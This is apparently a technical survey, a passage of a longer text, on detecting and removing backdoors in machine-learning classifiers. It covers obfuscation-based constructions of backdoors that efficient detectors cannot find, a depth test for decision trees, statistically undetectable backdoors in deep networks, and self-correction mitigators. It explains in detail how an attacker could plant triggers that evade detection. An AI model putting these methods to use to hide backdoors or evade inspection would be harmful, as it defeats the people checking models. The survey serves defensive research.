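and both a and b are negligible. The example oracle doesn't help, because D is uniform and the detector can label random inputs by running f′ itself. As in the earlier attacks, a random choice of K can stand in for the worst one.

The defender fails even when given the trigger to examine, whereas undetectable backdoors in whole models only have to evade a defender who has no particular input to examine.

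### The obstacle is computational

Against the same attacker, a defender with unlimited time wins with probability approaching 1 as n grows, because the voting detector protects any class with polynomial-length descriptions when ε is exponentially small. The best win probability that a polynomial-time defender can guarantee stays at 1/2.

Against this attacker, a defender with enough time could try every key. For n = 100, the defender would compare C_K with f′ on 200 random inputs for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible keys. If different keys behave like unrelated random functions, only the right one is likely to match on every input. The defender would then compute C_K(x′) with that key and check it against f′(x′). At a billion keys a second, the search would take up to 40 trillion years. For n = 20, there are only about a million keys, so the search would be easy. The theorem concerns what happens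 as n grows, not any particular size.

This attack uses a uniform D, and the attacker has a valid f* for every trigger. The earlier attack on a shattered set needed an unusual distribution of inputs, and its attacker usually had no valid f*. The attacker here also runs in polynomial time, so the defence would still fail if the attacker were held to the same computational limit as the defender.

### How safe the assumptions are

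The theorem has to rest on an unproven assumption, because it would be false if P equalled NP. A learner could then find a circuit that fits its examples in polynomial time, so polynomial-size circuits would be efficiently PAC learnable and therefore efficiently defendable. iO would still exist, because the obfuscator could quickly find the first equivalent circuit, but one-way functions wouldn't. So assuming iO alone isn't enough to prove the theorem. One-way functions alone make circuits hard to learn, but a class that is hard to learn may still be easy to defend, as the random functions showed.

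Barak and colleagues began the study of iO in 2001. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, constructed it for all polynomial-size circuits from four assumptions. Their conference version followed in 2021. Roughly, the assumptions are as follows:

- **SXDH.** In certain pairs of algebraic groups, someone who sees gᵃ and gᵇ can't tell gᵃᵇ from a random element.
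- **Learning with errors (LWE).** Linear equations modulo a prime look random if each contains a small error.
- **Learning parity with noise (LPN), modulo a prime.** Linear equations also look random if most are exactly right and a small share are badly wrong.
- **A very simple pseudorandom generator.** Each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits, yet the generator stretches n bits to n^(1+τ) for some τ above 0.

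The last assumption already implies that one-way functions exist, so the four assumptions together imply both premises of Theorem 5.5. The cryptographer Yuval Ishai told Quanta Magazine (2020) that "barring a really surprising development, these assumptions will stand".

All four assumptions have to hold against subexponential-time attackers, a stronger requirement than security against polynomial-time ones. Jain and Jin (Abhishek Jain, not Aayush Jain of the 2020 paper) trace this kind of requirement to the definition of iO. To confirm that someone had broken an obfuscator, a referee would have to check that the two original circuits agree on all 2ⁿ inputs, where n is the input length. Every known security proof for general-purpose iO loses a factor exponential in n. The builder can compensate with a larger security parameter λ. If breaking the assumptions takes 2^(λᶜ) steps for some constant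 c, then setting λ = n^(2/c) raises this to 2^(n²), which far exceeds a loss of 2ⁿ. The obfuscator remains efficient in theory because λ is still polynomial in n.

*Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (August 2026) rules out a broad family of efficient security proofs for quantum iO, namely those that treat the attacker as a black box and start from assumptions whose failure an efficient referee could confirm. The result doesn't undermine the construction by Jain and colleagues, which is classical and whose proof has an exponential loss.

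Defenders with quantum computers are a more direct concern, because Shor's algorithm would let them compute discrete logarithms efficiently and break SXDH. The 2020 construction therefore doesn't establish the theorem against a quantum defender. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several proposed obfuscators meant to resist quantum attacks, including one that depends on a newly formulated variant of LWE. Researchers have had less time to attack newer assumptions, so the quantum version of the theorem has weaker support.

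In October 2026, several famous hardness conjectures were announced to be false within a few weeks of each other, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026). They included the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), its stronger version and the 3SUM conjecture. ETH states that solving 3SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n. The 3SAT problem is to decide whether any assignment of the variables satisfies an AND of ORs with at most three conditions each.

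None of these is among the four assumptions behind iO, and the new 3SAT algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give their running time as

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

For a million variables, the exponent is about 97% of n, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring the hidden constant. As n grows, the exponent eventually exceeds n to any fixed power below 1, such as n^0.99. Subexponential security only requires attacks to take 2^(λᶜ) steps for some positive c, which may be far below 1. An algorithm this slow is therefore compatible with the assumptions that iO needs. Brunner and colleagues also think that the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 remains plausible. It rules out exponents of L^(1−ε) for formulas of length L, where ε is a positive constant.

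Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI, which announced one of the algorithms, had checked for consequences for encryption and was reasonably sure there were none. This is OpenAI's own assessment, and everyday encryption doesn't depend on all four assumptions. There is still reason for some caution about iO, since researchers had built on ETH for 27 years before it failed.

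### Which circuits are hard to defend

Theorem 5.5 rules out a single efficient detector that works for every polynomial-size circuit. It does not imply that any useful classifier is hard to defend. The attacker's honest function is pseudorandom, so its outputs look random to anyone without the key and would be of no use to a bank, for example.

The proof depends on this unpredictability. Suppose the bank knows that the honest classifier f is a conjunction of conditions on the application, but the company has supplied it as an obfuscated circuit. The bank can still run the efficient learner for conjunctions inside the voting detector, stopping any run that takes too long. Obfuscation doesn't affect the learner, which uses only examples and not the circuit itself. Only f has to be a conjunction.

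The theorem extends to polynomial-size neural networks with arbitrary weights, since a network can imitate a circuit gate by gate. Networks produced by ordinary training are a much narrower set, and whether they are obfuscated in some informal sense is a separate question. The attacker in the theorem writes the circuit directly, but Kaneko proves that an attacker limited to polynomial-time data poisoning can't install a backdoor whose trigger condition is infeasible to learn from labelled examples.

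The attack also fails if the defender knows how the attacker built the circuit. Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender with the unpunctured key K could easily detect the trigger. The defender computes C_K(x′) and rejects if it differs from f′(x′). The two values differ exactly when the pair has been tampered with, so the defender wins every game with one extra evaluation.

In the proof, knowing K breaks only the last step of the chain. The defender still can't tell f from f̃, because iO holds even against someone who knows both original circuits. But C_K(x*) no longer looks random to the defender, so the wrong constant in f* is obvious. A defender who saw the circuit before obfuscation could also detect the backdoor, because the special case for x* would be visible.

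### Circuits of logarithmic depth

Question 7.1 is whether polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. It is the natural next case because neither main result settles it. These circuits are hard to learn under the assumption about cube roots, so Corollary 5.2 doesn't provide a defence. Theorem 5.5 doesn't provide an attack either, because its proof doesn't guarantee that f and f* have logarithmic depth.

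The attack's pseudorandom function and its obfuscator would both have to change. The tree construction applies a generator n times in succession, so the depth of its circuit grows at least in proportion to n. Cryptographers have shallower pseudorandom functions based on more specific assumptions, but the attacker would also need to puncture and obfuscate them without adding much depth. The definition of iO requires the obfuscator to run in polynomial time, which limits the size of its output but does not guarantee that the output is shallow. The attack would therefore need an obfuscator that keeps shallow circuits shallow.

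The hardness of learning these circuits doesn't provide an attack either, because the defender receives a circuit that already computes the cube roots. The attacker would have to hide a changed answer some other way.

Shallow circuits also have a simpler structure that a detector might exploit. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output feeds at most one other gate, so it has the shape of a tree. One can unfold any circuit into a formula by copying each part whose output feeds several gates. If every gate has at most two inputs, a circuit of depth 20 becomes a formula with at most 2²⁰, or about a million, leaves. At depth 100 the same procedure could produce 2¹⁰⁰ leaves, so it is practical only for shallow circuits.

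Christiano and colleagues' 2025 conference paper left open whether formulas can be defended efficiently, and nobody appears to have published an answer by late 2026. An efficient detector would make formulas the missing natural example, while an impossibility proof would show that efficient defence also fails for a much simpler kind of circuit.

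## Decision trees: a defence that costs one evaluation

Each input to a decision tree follows a single path. Christiano and colleagues prove that the length of this path is enough to detect a backdoor if the inputs are uniformly distributed. In a formula, by contrast, many gates contribute to each answer, so a defender can't easily tell which ones an attacker has altered.

In a decision tree over n-bit inputs, each internal node tests one of the n bits and has two branches, one for 0 and one for 1. An input starts at the root, takes the branch that matches its bit at each node, and ends at a leaf, which holds the answer 0 or 1. The size s of a tree is its number of leaves. The depth of an input x in a tree f, written Depth(f, x), is the number of different bits tested on the path to its leaf. Repeated tests of the same bit don't count, because otherwise they would make a tree with no backdoor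 look suspicious.

Theorem 6.1 in the paper concerns trees with at most s leaves, where s is polynomial in n. Under the uniform distribution, this class is efficiently defendable by a detector that makes no calls to the example oracle and takes about as long as evaluating one tree. The detector rejects x′ if

2^(−Depth(f′, x′)) ≤ δ/s

and accepts otherwise. A leaf at depth k receives a 2⁻ᵏ share of uniform inputs, so the left-hand side is the share of all inputs that end at the same leaf as x′. The guarantee holds whenever ε is below δ²/s².

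### A change to one application

Suppose each loan application has 30 bits. The honest tree tests bit 1 and refuses the loan if that bit is 0. Otherwise it tests bit 2, refusing the loan on 0 and approving it on 1. The tree has three leaves, at depths 1, 2 and 2.

The trigger x* begins with 0, so it reaches a refusal leaf at depth 1 of the honest tree. To approve this application and change nothing else, the company replaces that leaf with a chain of tests on bits 2 to 30. An application that differs from x* at any of these tests goes to a leaf with the old answer, and only one that matches x* on all 30 bits reaches the new approval leaf. The tampered tree has 32 leaves and differs from the honest one on only one of about a billion inputs, but the depth of x* has increased from 1 to 30.

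An ordinary application reaches depth 15 of the chain only if it matches x* on the first 14 bits, which happens once in 16,384 times.

The company might look for a different tree that approves x* at a shallower leaf. A leaf at depth k fixes k bits, and the honest tree's leaf fixes only bit 1, so at least a 2^(−k−1) share of applications reach both leaves. The two trees disagree on all of these applications. If the company can change at most 2.5 answers in a billion, k must be at least 28, however it arranges the tests.

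### The proof

In the general proof, a leaf is small if it receives at most a δ/s share of inputs. The tree has at most s leaves, so its small leaves together receive at most s · δ/s = δ of all inputs. The detector therefore rejects an honest pair with probability at most δ.

Next, consider the leaf L that the trigger reaches in f and the leaf L* that it reaches in f*. On every input that belongs to both leaves, f gives the answer f(x*) and f* gives the opposite answer. For an ε-valid backdoor, this overlap has probability at most ε. An input is in the overlap if it matches x* on every bit that either path tests, and there are at most Depth(f, x*) + Depth(f*, x*) such bits. So

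2^(−Depth(f, x\*)) · 2^(−Depth(f\*, x\*)) ≤ Pr(L ∩ L\*) ≤ ε < (δ/s)².

The product of the two leaves' probabilities is below (δ/s)², so they can't both be above δ/s, and at least one leaf is small. The attacker chose f before the random draw of x*, so x* reaches a small leaf of f with probability at most δ. The attacker can escape detection only in that case, by building f* without that small leaf. Otherwise L*, the leaf in f*, is small and the detector rejects. Both error rates are therefore at most δ, and the detector wins with probability at least 1 − δ.

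### A tree with 1,000 leaves

With s = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the cut-off δ/s is one in 20,000. A leaf at depth 14 receives one input in 16,384, which is above the cut-off, but a leaf at depth 15 receives only one in 32,768. The detector therefore rejects every input that reaches depth 15 or more, and the guarantee holds for ε below 2.5 in a billion. A thousand leaves at depth 15 or more receive at most 1,000/32,768 of inputs, or 3.1%, so the detector wins with probability at least 96.9%. This is slightly better than the theorem's bound because depths are whole numbers.

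An honest tree can come close to this false-alarm rate. Suppose it uses five tests to single out one applicant in 32, then sorts this group into 995 leaves, 966 of them at depth 15. The detector flags 2.9% of all applicants, always the same people. The bank can't tell from depth alone whether a rule that affects very few applicants is legitimate. Moving the cut-off one level deeper halves the bound on both error rates but requires ε to be four times smaller.

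In exchange for its speed, the detector also tolerates fewer changes by the attacker. For 100-bit inputs there are at most about 2⁹⁶²⁰ trees with 1,000 leaves, so the VC dimension d is at most 9,620. At the same 95% confidence, the slow voting detector works if the attacker changes up to one answer in 2.9 million, while the depth detector's guarantee requires fewer than one in 400 million.

### Where the proof uses uniform inputs

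The proof uses uniformity to convert depth into probability, and again to show that the overlap of two large leaves can't be very small.

The conversion fails if bits are biased. Suppose each bit is independently 1 with probability 0.99, and an honest tree contains a chain of 15 tests that continues as long as the bits are 1. About 86% of inputs reach the end of the chain, and the detector would reject them all. The defender can fix this by replacing 2^(−depth) with the leaf's actual probability, which is the product of the probabilities of the bits on its path. The overlap still has probability at least Pr(L) · Pr(L*), because the bits are independent. The defence therefore extends to any distribution with independent bits (a product distribution), but a defender who doesn't know the biases has to estimate them from examples.

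Correlated bits cause a worse problem. Suppose a bank's form has a box for "existing customer" and six questions with 32 boxes each. Half the applicants are new customers, who leave the first box empty and tick one random box per question. The rest are existing customers, and the bank's software ticks every box for them. The honest tree tests only the first box and approves existing customers.

Now the accomplice drawn at random is a new customer. The company's tree first tests the six boxes that this person ticked. It approves the loan if all six are ticked and otherwise applies the honest test. Existing customers pass all six tests and get their loans as before. The probability that a random applicant is a new customer who ticked the same six boxes is 2⁻³¹, so the backdoor changes fewer than one answer in two billion. Yet the accomplice's leaf has depth 6, and half of all applicants reach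 it. The detector therefore accepts the accomplice whether it counts bits or measures the leaf's probability. The same construction works for every new customer, so the detector misses half of all triggers. The voting detector would still catch nearly all of them, since its guarantee covers every distribution.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that a similar approach would give fast detectors for other piecewise constant functions, perhaps even for non-uniform inputs. The example shows that, for correlated inputs, such a detector would need more information than the size of one leaf.

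A defender also can't easily check that inputs are uniform. *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning* (2025) builds on a classic result that distinguishing the uniform distribution from one far from it takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples, or about 10¹⁵ for n = 100. The paper considers distributions that a shallow tree can split into parts, with inputs uniform within each part. A defender who knew these parts could apply the depth test within the one that contains x′, counting only the bits left free there, though ε would have to be smaller. But the paper proves that a small number of random samples isn't enough to determine even how deep the tree must be.

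### Learning trees from examples and queries

The best general algorithm for learning decision trees from random examples dates from 1989. Servedio credits it to Ehrenfeucht and Haussler and gives its running time as n^O(log s) for any distribution, where n is the number of input bits and s is the number of leaves. It relies on a tree's rank, roughly the depth of the largest complete binary tree contained in it. A complete tree of depth r has 2ʳ leaves, so the rank is at most log₂ s. Given m examples, the algorithm finds a tree of rank r that fits them all in about m · (n + 1)²ʳ steps. For 100 bits and 1,000 leaves, the rank can be 9, which means about 10³⁶ steps per example.

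The obstacle is computing time, since the number of examples needed is modest. *On Learning and Testing Decision Tree* (2021) gives a learner for the uniform distribution that needs on the order of (s log n)/α examples, where α is the error parameter. For the same trees, Servedio's bound for consistent learners is about 670,000 examples at 1% error and 99% confidence.

No polynomial-time learner is known even for uniformly distributed inputs. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (July 2026) still quotes a time of n^O(log(s/α)) for a learner that also checks whether its samples look suitably uniform. One reason for the difficulty is that a tree with 2ᵏ leaves can compute any k-junta, a function that depends on only k of the n bits. A polynomial-time learner for trees would therefore also learn juntas with k = log n. According to *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields*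 (2025), the first improvement on exhaustive search took about n^(0.7k) steps. Servedio puts the current record at n^(0.6k), which is 10¹⁸ steps for n = 1,000 and k = 10.

*Open Problem* (2022) adds that any statistical-query algorithm, one that uses only estimated averages over the examples, needs n^Ω(log s) such estimates. This doesn't rule out a fast learner. Parities are also hard for statistical-query algorithms, but Gaussian elimination learns them quickly by using the individual examples.

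Some related problems are easier. Christiano and colleagues note that polynomial-time learners exist for decision trees under certain product distributions. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) credits O'Donnell and Servedio with a polynomial-time learner for monotone trees, in which changing a bit from 0 to 1 never changes the answer from 1 to 0.

The earlier, slower defence for trees uses a polynomial-time query learner, a 1993 method of Kushilevitz and Mansour. As Servedio describes it, the method writes the function as a weighted sum of parities. For a tree with s leaves, the absolute weights add up to at most s, so relatively few parities matter. The learner groups parities by which of the first few bits they include, uses queries to estimate each group's total squared weight, and discards the groups where that total is small. It then splits the remaining groups and repeats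 the process until it has found the important parities.

Servedio also lists query learners that work for polynomial-size trees under every distribution. Like the learner for monotone DNF formulas, they may query inputs that D almost never produces, so they don't immediately provide a defence under every distribution.

Much of the recent work concerns proper learning, where the hypothesis must itself be a decision tree. *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (2021) does this with queries under the uniform distribution, in n^O(log log n) time for polynomial-size trees. Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces*, analyse a greedy method closer to those used in practice. At each step, the method scores every leaf by multiplying the probability of reaching it by the chance that redrawing its most influential bit changes the answer,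 then splits the leaf with the highest score. They extend an earlier guarantee from the uniform distribution to all product distributions, but the guarantee is very loose. If the target is a complete tree with 1,024 leaves and the allowed error is 1%, the bound allows the learned tree to have about 10²⁴³ leaves.

*Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) shows that queries don't remove the hardness of proper learning when the learner has to work for every distribution. This doesn't affect the defender, whose hypothesis needn't be a tree.

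### In what sense defence is faster

Christiano and colleagues claim that their detector is faster than any learner for this class if a call to the example oracle takes about as long as evaluating a tree. To see why, consider complete trees that test the first nine bits and have a random answer at each of their 512 leaves. Each example or query reveals the answer at one leaf, so after 256 of them at least half the leaves are still unknown, and any hypothesis is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs on average. The detector evaluates the tree once, which the bank has to do anyway to decide on the loan.

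The detector has an advantage over the learner because it receives the tree's description. The fairer speed comparison is therefore with defences that use f′ only as a source of labels. The defence in Theorem 6.1 is faster than these because it examines the path that x′ takes through the tree, an approach Christiano and colleagues call mechanistic.

The theorem doesn't show that trees are hard to learn. Even if someone found a polynomial-time algorithm that learns them from uniform random examples, the detector would still be faster. Servedio reports that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm learns juntas on O(log n) bits under every distribution. Polynomial-size trees include these juntas, so this is evidence that trees are hard to learn too. But the hardness result allows arbitrary distributions, while the depth defence requires the uniform distribution, so the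 two results together don't separate defence from learning in either setting.

The speed also depends on receiving the function as a tree. If the company supplies an obfuscated circuit that computes the same function, the bank has no leaf depth to measure. It must instead use the voting detector, which relearns the function 600 times at 95% confidence.

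## Judging or repairing the whole model instead of one input

The depth test follows an input through the tree, so the bank can't run it without one. When the company first delivers a classifier, the bank has no suspicious application to examine, but it may want to know whether the company has tampered with the model. If it can't find out, it may still want a version it can trust.

### Models with no sign of tampering

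The 1,024 indicator functions from the defendability game show how much seeing the input helps a defender. The honest function and its replacement are each uniformly random on their own, so a tester who receives only the function can do no better than guess at random, even with unlimited computing time. A defender who also receives the input wins with probability 1,023/1,024.

To judge a model on its own, a tester needs a standard for honest models. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues based this standard on a training algorithm that the client specifies and the trainer claims to have run. Their backdoors come with a secret key, which lets anyone who holds it reverse the classifier's answer by slightly changing the input. A backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time test has more than a negligible advantage in telling the tampered classifiers from honestly trained ones, where the advantage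 is the difference between the rates at which the test flags each kind. If a fair coin decides which kind the tester receives, a test with advantage a lets the tester guess correctly with probability 1/2 + a/2.

Their black-box theorem covers every training procedure. If one-way functions exist and the inputs are long enough, an attacker can add a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect by querying the classifier. Seeing many altered inputs doesn't help an observer produce new ones. The theorem doesn't rule out detection by a tester who reads the classifier's description, but even that tester can't efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor.

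The white-box theorems cover two much narrower families, both of them networks with one hidden layer:

- **Random Fourier features.** The hidden layer has random weights and cosine activations, and the trainer fits only the output layer. The backdoor is undetectable if certain lattice problems, which also underlie post-quantum cryptography, are hard in the worst case.
- **Random ReLU networks.** The hidden units output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Here the assumption is that no efficient algorithm can find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a random graph.

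In both cases the tester sees all the weights and the training data, and the trainer tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. With the random-feature backdoors, an observer who has seen one input before and after the change that triggers the backdoor can apply the same change to any other input.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a backdoor. For a client who can inspect the weights, they prove this only for the two families above, and they call the result a proof of concept because trainers usually adjust all the layers. The client could instead demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm. That proof would also have to cover the random numbers, and it would be little use to a bank that is paying the company to choose the algorithm.

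Undetectable backdoors also limit what anyone can certify about a model. Suppose a training algorithm always produced robust classifiers, meaning that no small change to an input could reverse their answer. An attacker with an undetectable backdoor for this algorithm could produce classifiers that look the same, but for which every input has a nearby input with the opposite answer. An efficient test that certified the robust classifiers and rejected the backdoored ones would detect the backdoor, so no such test exists.

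### Deep networks and unlimited testers

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks and to testers with unlimited computing time. Its theorem has three conditions. The first layer must multiply the n input numbers by a fixed random Gaussian matrix to produce m numbers, where m is smaller than n. The remaining layers together must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be integers from a bounded range.

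Every efficient training algorithm for such networks then has a backdoored version whose models are within about √(m/n) of the honest ones in total variation distance, ignoring logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest advantage any test can have. If the first layer reduces 10,000 numbers to 100, the distance is about 0.1, and a tester wins the coin game at most about 55% of the time. This advantage is small but not negligible, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient tester can roughly achieve it. The backdoor is therefore hard to detect only when the first layer compresses its input heavily.

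This backdoor lets the trainer take any input and find a different one for which the network gives almost the same output, but it doesn't reverse answers. Under lattice assumptions, no efficient algorithm without the key can find a pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The ratio between the output distances achievable without the key and with it grows roughly as 2^(n/m). A tester with unlimited computing power could find such pairs by exhaustive search, but honest networks contain them too, so finding one isn't evidence of tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest trainer could use the key to prove that it had trained the model.

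They also point out that the 2022 paper didn't address whether someone without a backdoor's key could do as well as someone with it. This matters because a backdoor is dangerous only if its key gives an attacker some power that others lack. For the backdoor based on lattice problems, someone without the key can efficiently do better than someone with it. The theorem about undetectability still holds, but the key gives its owner less of an advantage than it seemed to.

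Both white-box results apply to particular network designs. Bogdanov and colleagues report that later researchers used indistinguishability obfuscation to cover a class of neural networks and language models, but that even the honest models in this class must contain obfuscated circuits.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, consider an attacker who tampers with the training data. Clean examples come from a distribution P₀. The attacker replaces each one, with probability γ, by an example from another distribution P_b, and someone then trains a model in a standard way. A fair coin decides whether the detector receives a model trained on clean data or on altered data. The detector also receives some extra clean examples. Its risk is the probability that it gives the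 wrong verdict, and an α-error detector is one whose risk is at most α for every permitted pair of P₀ and P_b. (The letter α here measures wrong verdicts and not a learner's error.)

An α-error detector corresponds to a confidence of 1 − α in the defendability game. Both definitions average over a fair coin, so the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at most 2α under both definitions. They differ in what counts as a miss. In the game, an invalid backdoor never counts against the detector, so a detector that accepts everything is sometimes almost perfect. In the hypothesis test, a detector that labels every model clean has a risk of exactly 1/2, because every altered training set counts, even if the alteration doesn't change any of the resulting classifier's answers.

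False alarms make up half of the risk in this definition. Pichler and colleagues observe that the published results for almost all defences cover only backdoored models and omit false alarms on clean ones.

No detector can succeed if P₀ and P_b may be almost the same, so Pichler and colleagues require their total variation distance to be at least 1 − b for a small b, which means the two distributions barely overlap. Even so, if there are infinitely many possible training examples, every detector has a worst-case risk of 1/2. This holds even for a detector that sees the training data and knows P₀ exactly, so it also holds for one that sees only the trained model.

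If there are X possible examples, a detector with risk α can exist only if the number of training examples is at least about

√(bX · ln(1/(2α))),

for large X. The birthday problem explains this formula. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over all X possibilities, and the attacker replaces every example with one from a random subset containing a share b of them. Until some value appears twice, the altered dataset looks exactly like a clean one, and repeats become likely only when the number of examples approaches the square root of the subset's size. With b = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the bound for black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels is about 10¹¹⁶ training examples. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, it is about 60.

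Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible when there are few enough possible examples. If there are only 100 possible examples and the attacker replaces a tenth of the data, their bound guarantees a detector with a risk of 10% once there are about 3.8 million training examples. This detector has to see the training data and know P₀, so it needs far more information than the bank has.

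Pichler and colleagues extend their impossibility result to a detector that also receives one input. Half the time the detector gets a clean model with a clean input, and half the time a backdoored model with a backdoored input. With infinitely many possible examples, its worst-case risk is still 1/2. This setup closely resembles the defendability game, where the voting detector does well whenever dε is small. The voting detector can succeed because f belongs to a known class F and the trigger comes from D, whereas the hypothesis test doesn't restrict the honest labels to any class and lets the attacker choose the distribution of triggers. They conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attacker or the data.

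Pichler and colleagues make the link to PAC learning through out-of-distribution detection, the task of deciding whether data come from a familiar distribution. This task is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given enough clean data, comes as close as desired to the best possible test, at a rate that holds for every permitted pair of distributions. Pichler and colleagues apply this definition to whole training sets. They prove that the task is then PAC learnable exactly when a detector with the training set and enough clean examples can do almost as well as one that knows both P₀ and P_b.

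Here the defender has to learn what clean data look like, rather than the function f as in Christiano and colleagues' theorem. The equivalence is also of limited use to the bank, because it concerns detectors with access to the training set.

### Repair without detection

A bank that can't tell whether a model has a backdoor could train it a little further in the hope of removing one. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how this can fail. An attacker can rewrite any neural network as one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function and has a gradient of zero for every loss function. Gradient descent then leaves the network unchanged. A careful bank could notice the zero gradient, though, and would have good reason to be suspicious. The researchers left open how far their white-box backdoors can survive further training.

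They also analysed smoothing, in which the defender adds random noise to the input several times and averages the classifier's answers. If the true labels vary smoothly, this removes backdoors that change the input by much less than the noise does, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use larger changes. In their 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues add that an attacker with one target can alter the answers in the whole neighbourhood around it. Inputs there are so rare under D that the classifier's overall accuracy barely changes.

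The 2024 paper develops a method that queries the suspect function at other inputs. The algorithm, called a mitigator, can also draw correctly labelled examples from the true distribution if it needs them. A global mitigator returns a whole clean function, while a local mitigator returns a clean answer for one given input, which can take much less work.

A mitigator's output must be accurate and close to a canonical output that depends only on the data distribution, not on the suspect function. This must hold for every suspect function that is accurate enough on average, and the bank can check that accuracy on a labelled sample. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

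A mitigator could satisfy both requirements by ignoring the suspect function and training a new one, so mitigation is interesting only when it takes fewer resources than learning from scratch.

### Correcting a parity function

The main tool is random self-reducibility. A function has this property if its value on any input can be computed from its values on random inputs. Researchers used it in the 1980s to correct programs that were right on most inputs but wrong on some.

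A parity function is linear over bits, which means that

f(x) = f(x + r) + f(r)

for all strings x and r. Here addition is bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. Take the parity of bits 1 and 3 on four-bit inputs, and let x = 1011. Both bits are 1, so f(x) = 0. Suppose an attacker has changed the answer on this one input to 1. The defender picks a random string, say r = 0110, and computes x + r = 1101. The suspect function returns 1 on 1101 and 1 on 0110, and 1 + 1 = 0, which is the original answer.

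The method fails only if one of the two queries is the changed input. This happens when r = 0000 or r = 1011, so 14 of the 16 choices of r give the right answer. In general, r and x + r are each uniformly random, although they depend on each other. If the suspect function is wrong on at most an ε share of inputs, a single attempt is therefore wrong with probability at most 2ε. This holds for every x, including a trigger the attacker chose.

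The defender can repeat the procedure and take a majority vote. If ε is 1%, each vote is wrong at most 2% of the time, and the majority of 15 votes is wrong with probability below one in a billion. This takes 30 queries for any input length, while learning a parity on 1,000 bits takes about 1,000 random examples.

The method also tolerates errors that make learning hard. No efficient algorithm is known for learning a parity from random examples when 10% of the labels are wrong at random, and cryptographers rely on this being infeasible. But if a suspect function is wrong on 10% of inputs, each vote is still right at least 80% of the time.

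In the defendability game, parities need no such defence under the uniform distribution, because the attacker has no valid backdoor for any ε below 1/2. The correction method is more general because it allows f\* to be any function close to a parity.

As with the query learners, the correction fails if the defender queries strings that D rarely produces, because the attacker can change the answers on those strings without affecting the measured accuracy.

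### Fourier-heavy functions

In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues built a global mitigator for functions that combine several parities. Like the query learner for decision trees, it treats a function as a weighted sum of parities, with the function's two outputs written as 1 and −1. A function is τ-heavy if every nonzero weight is at least τ in absolute value.

The theorem requires uniform inputs. For classifiers with two answers, it also requires the true labels to differ from some τ-heavy function on at most a (τ/12)² share of inputs, and the suspect function's error rate to be no higher than this. The mitigator then has three steps:

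1. It queries the suspect function with the Goldreich-Levin algorithm to find the parities with large weights.
2. It discards the suspect function's weights and estimates new ones from correctly labelled examples.
3. It adds up the reweighted parities and returns the sign of the result.

The accuracy condition keeps each of the suspect function's weights within τ/3 of the corresponding weight in the clean function. A parity in the clean function therefore has a weight of at least 2τ/3 in the suspect function, and any other parity has a weight of at most τ/3. The search can separate the two groups, so with overwhelming probability it finds the same list whatever the attacker did. The output depends on the suspect function only through this list, so it is nearly independent of the attack.

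The number of queries the mitigator makes is polynomial in n and 1/τ, and the number of labelled examples it uses doesn't depend on n. Its output can have an error rate slightly above four times the limit set for the suspect function.

The class includes decision trees with at most log₂ n tests on any path, and functions that depend on only log₂ n bits. Both are (2/n)-heavy, so the mitigator runs in polynomial time. No known algorithm learns this class from random examples in polynomial time, and Goldwasser and colleagues cite a conjecture that no such algorithm exists.

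The accuracy condition is strict, though. For n = 1,024, τ is 1/512, and the suspect function may be wrong on at most one input in about 38 million, so a loan classifier that is right 99% of the time would be far too inaccurate. This limit covers the classifier's ordinary mistakes as well as the attacker's changes, while the limit ε in the defendability game covers only the changes.

### Linear and polynomial functions

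The local mitigators in the 2024 paper are for functions with real-valued outputs, such as a credit score. The basic version assumes that inputs are uniform on a convex set inside the n-dimensional unit ball. It also assumes that, on at least 99% of inputs, the true labels are within δ/(20n) of a linear function (possibly with a constant added) and the suspect function is within δ/(20n) of the labels. For every input x\*, the mitigator then returns an answer within δ of the linear function's value, except with negligible probability.

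The parity method doesn't carry over directly because, for a random point u in the set, x\* − u may lie outside the set, where the attacker can choose any answers. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two random points on a line through x\* so that each point on its own is uniform over the set. The suspect function is therefore probably accurate at both. The defender fits a linear function to the two answers, evaluates it at x\*, repeats this many times and takes the median of the results.

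Extrapolating from two points to x\* magnifies small errors. In high dimensions, most of the volume of a convex set lies near its boundary, so the two points are usually close together compared with their distance from x\*. A small error in the answer at either point can therefore cause an error about n times as large at x\*. With n = 1,000, for example, the suspect function must usually be accurate to within 0.00005 for the mitigator to guarantee an answer within 1.

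In return, the number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the mitigator needs no labelled examples. Learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to n.

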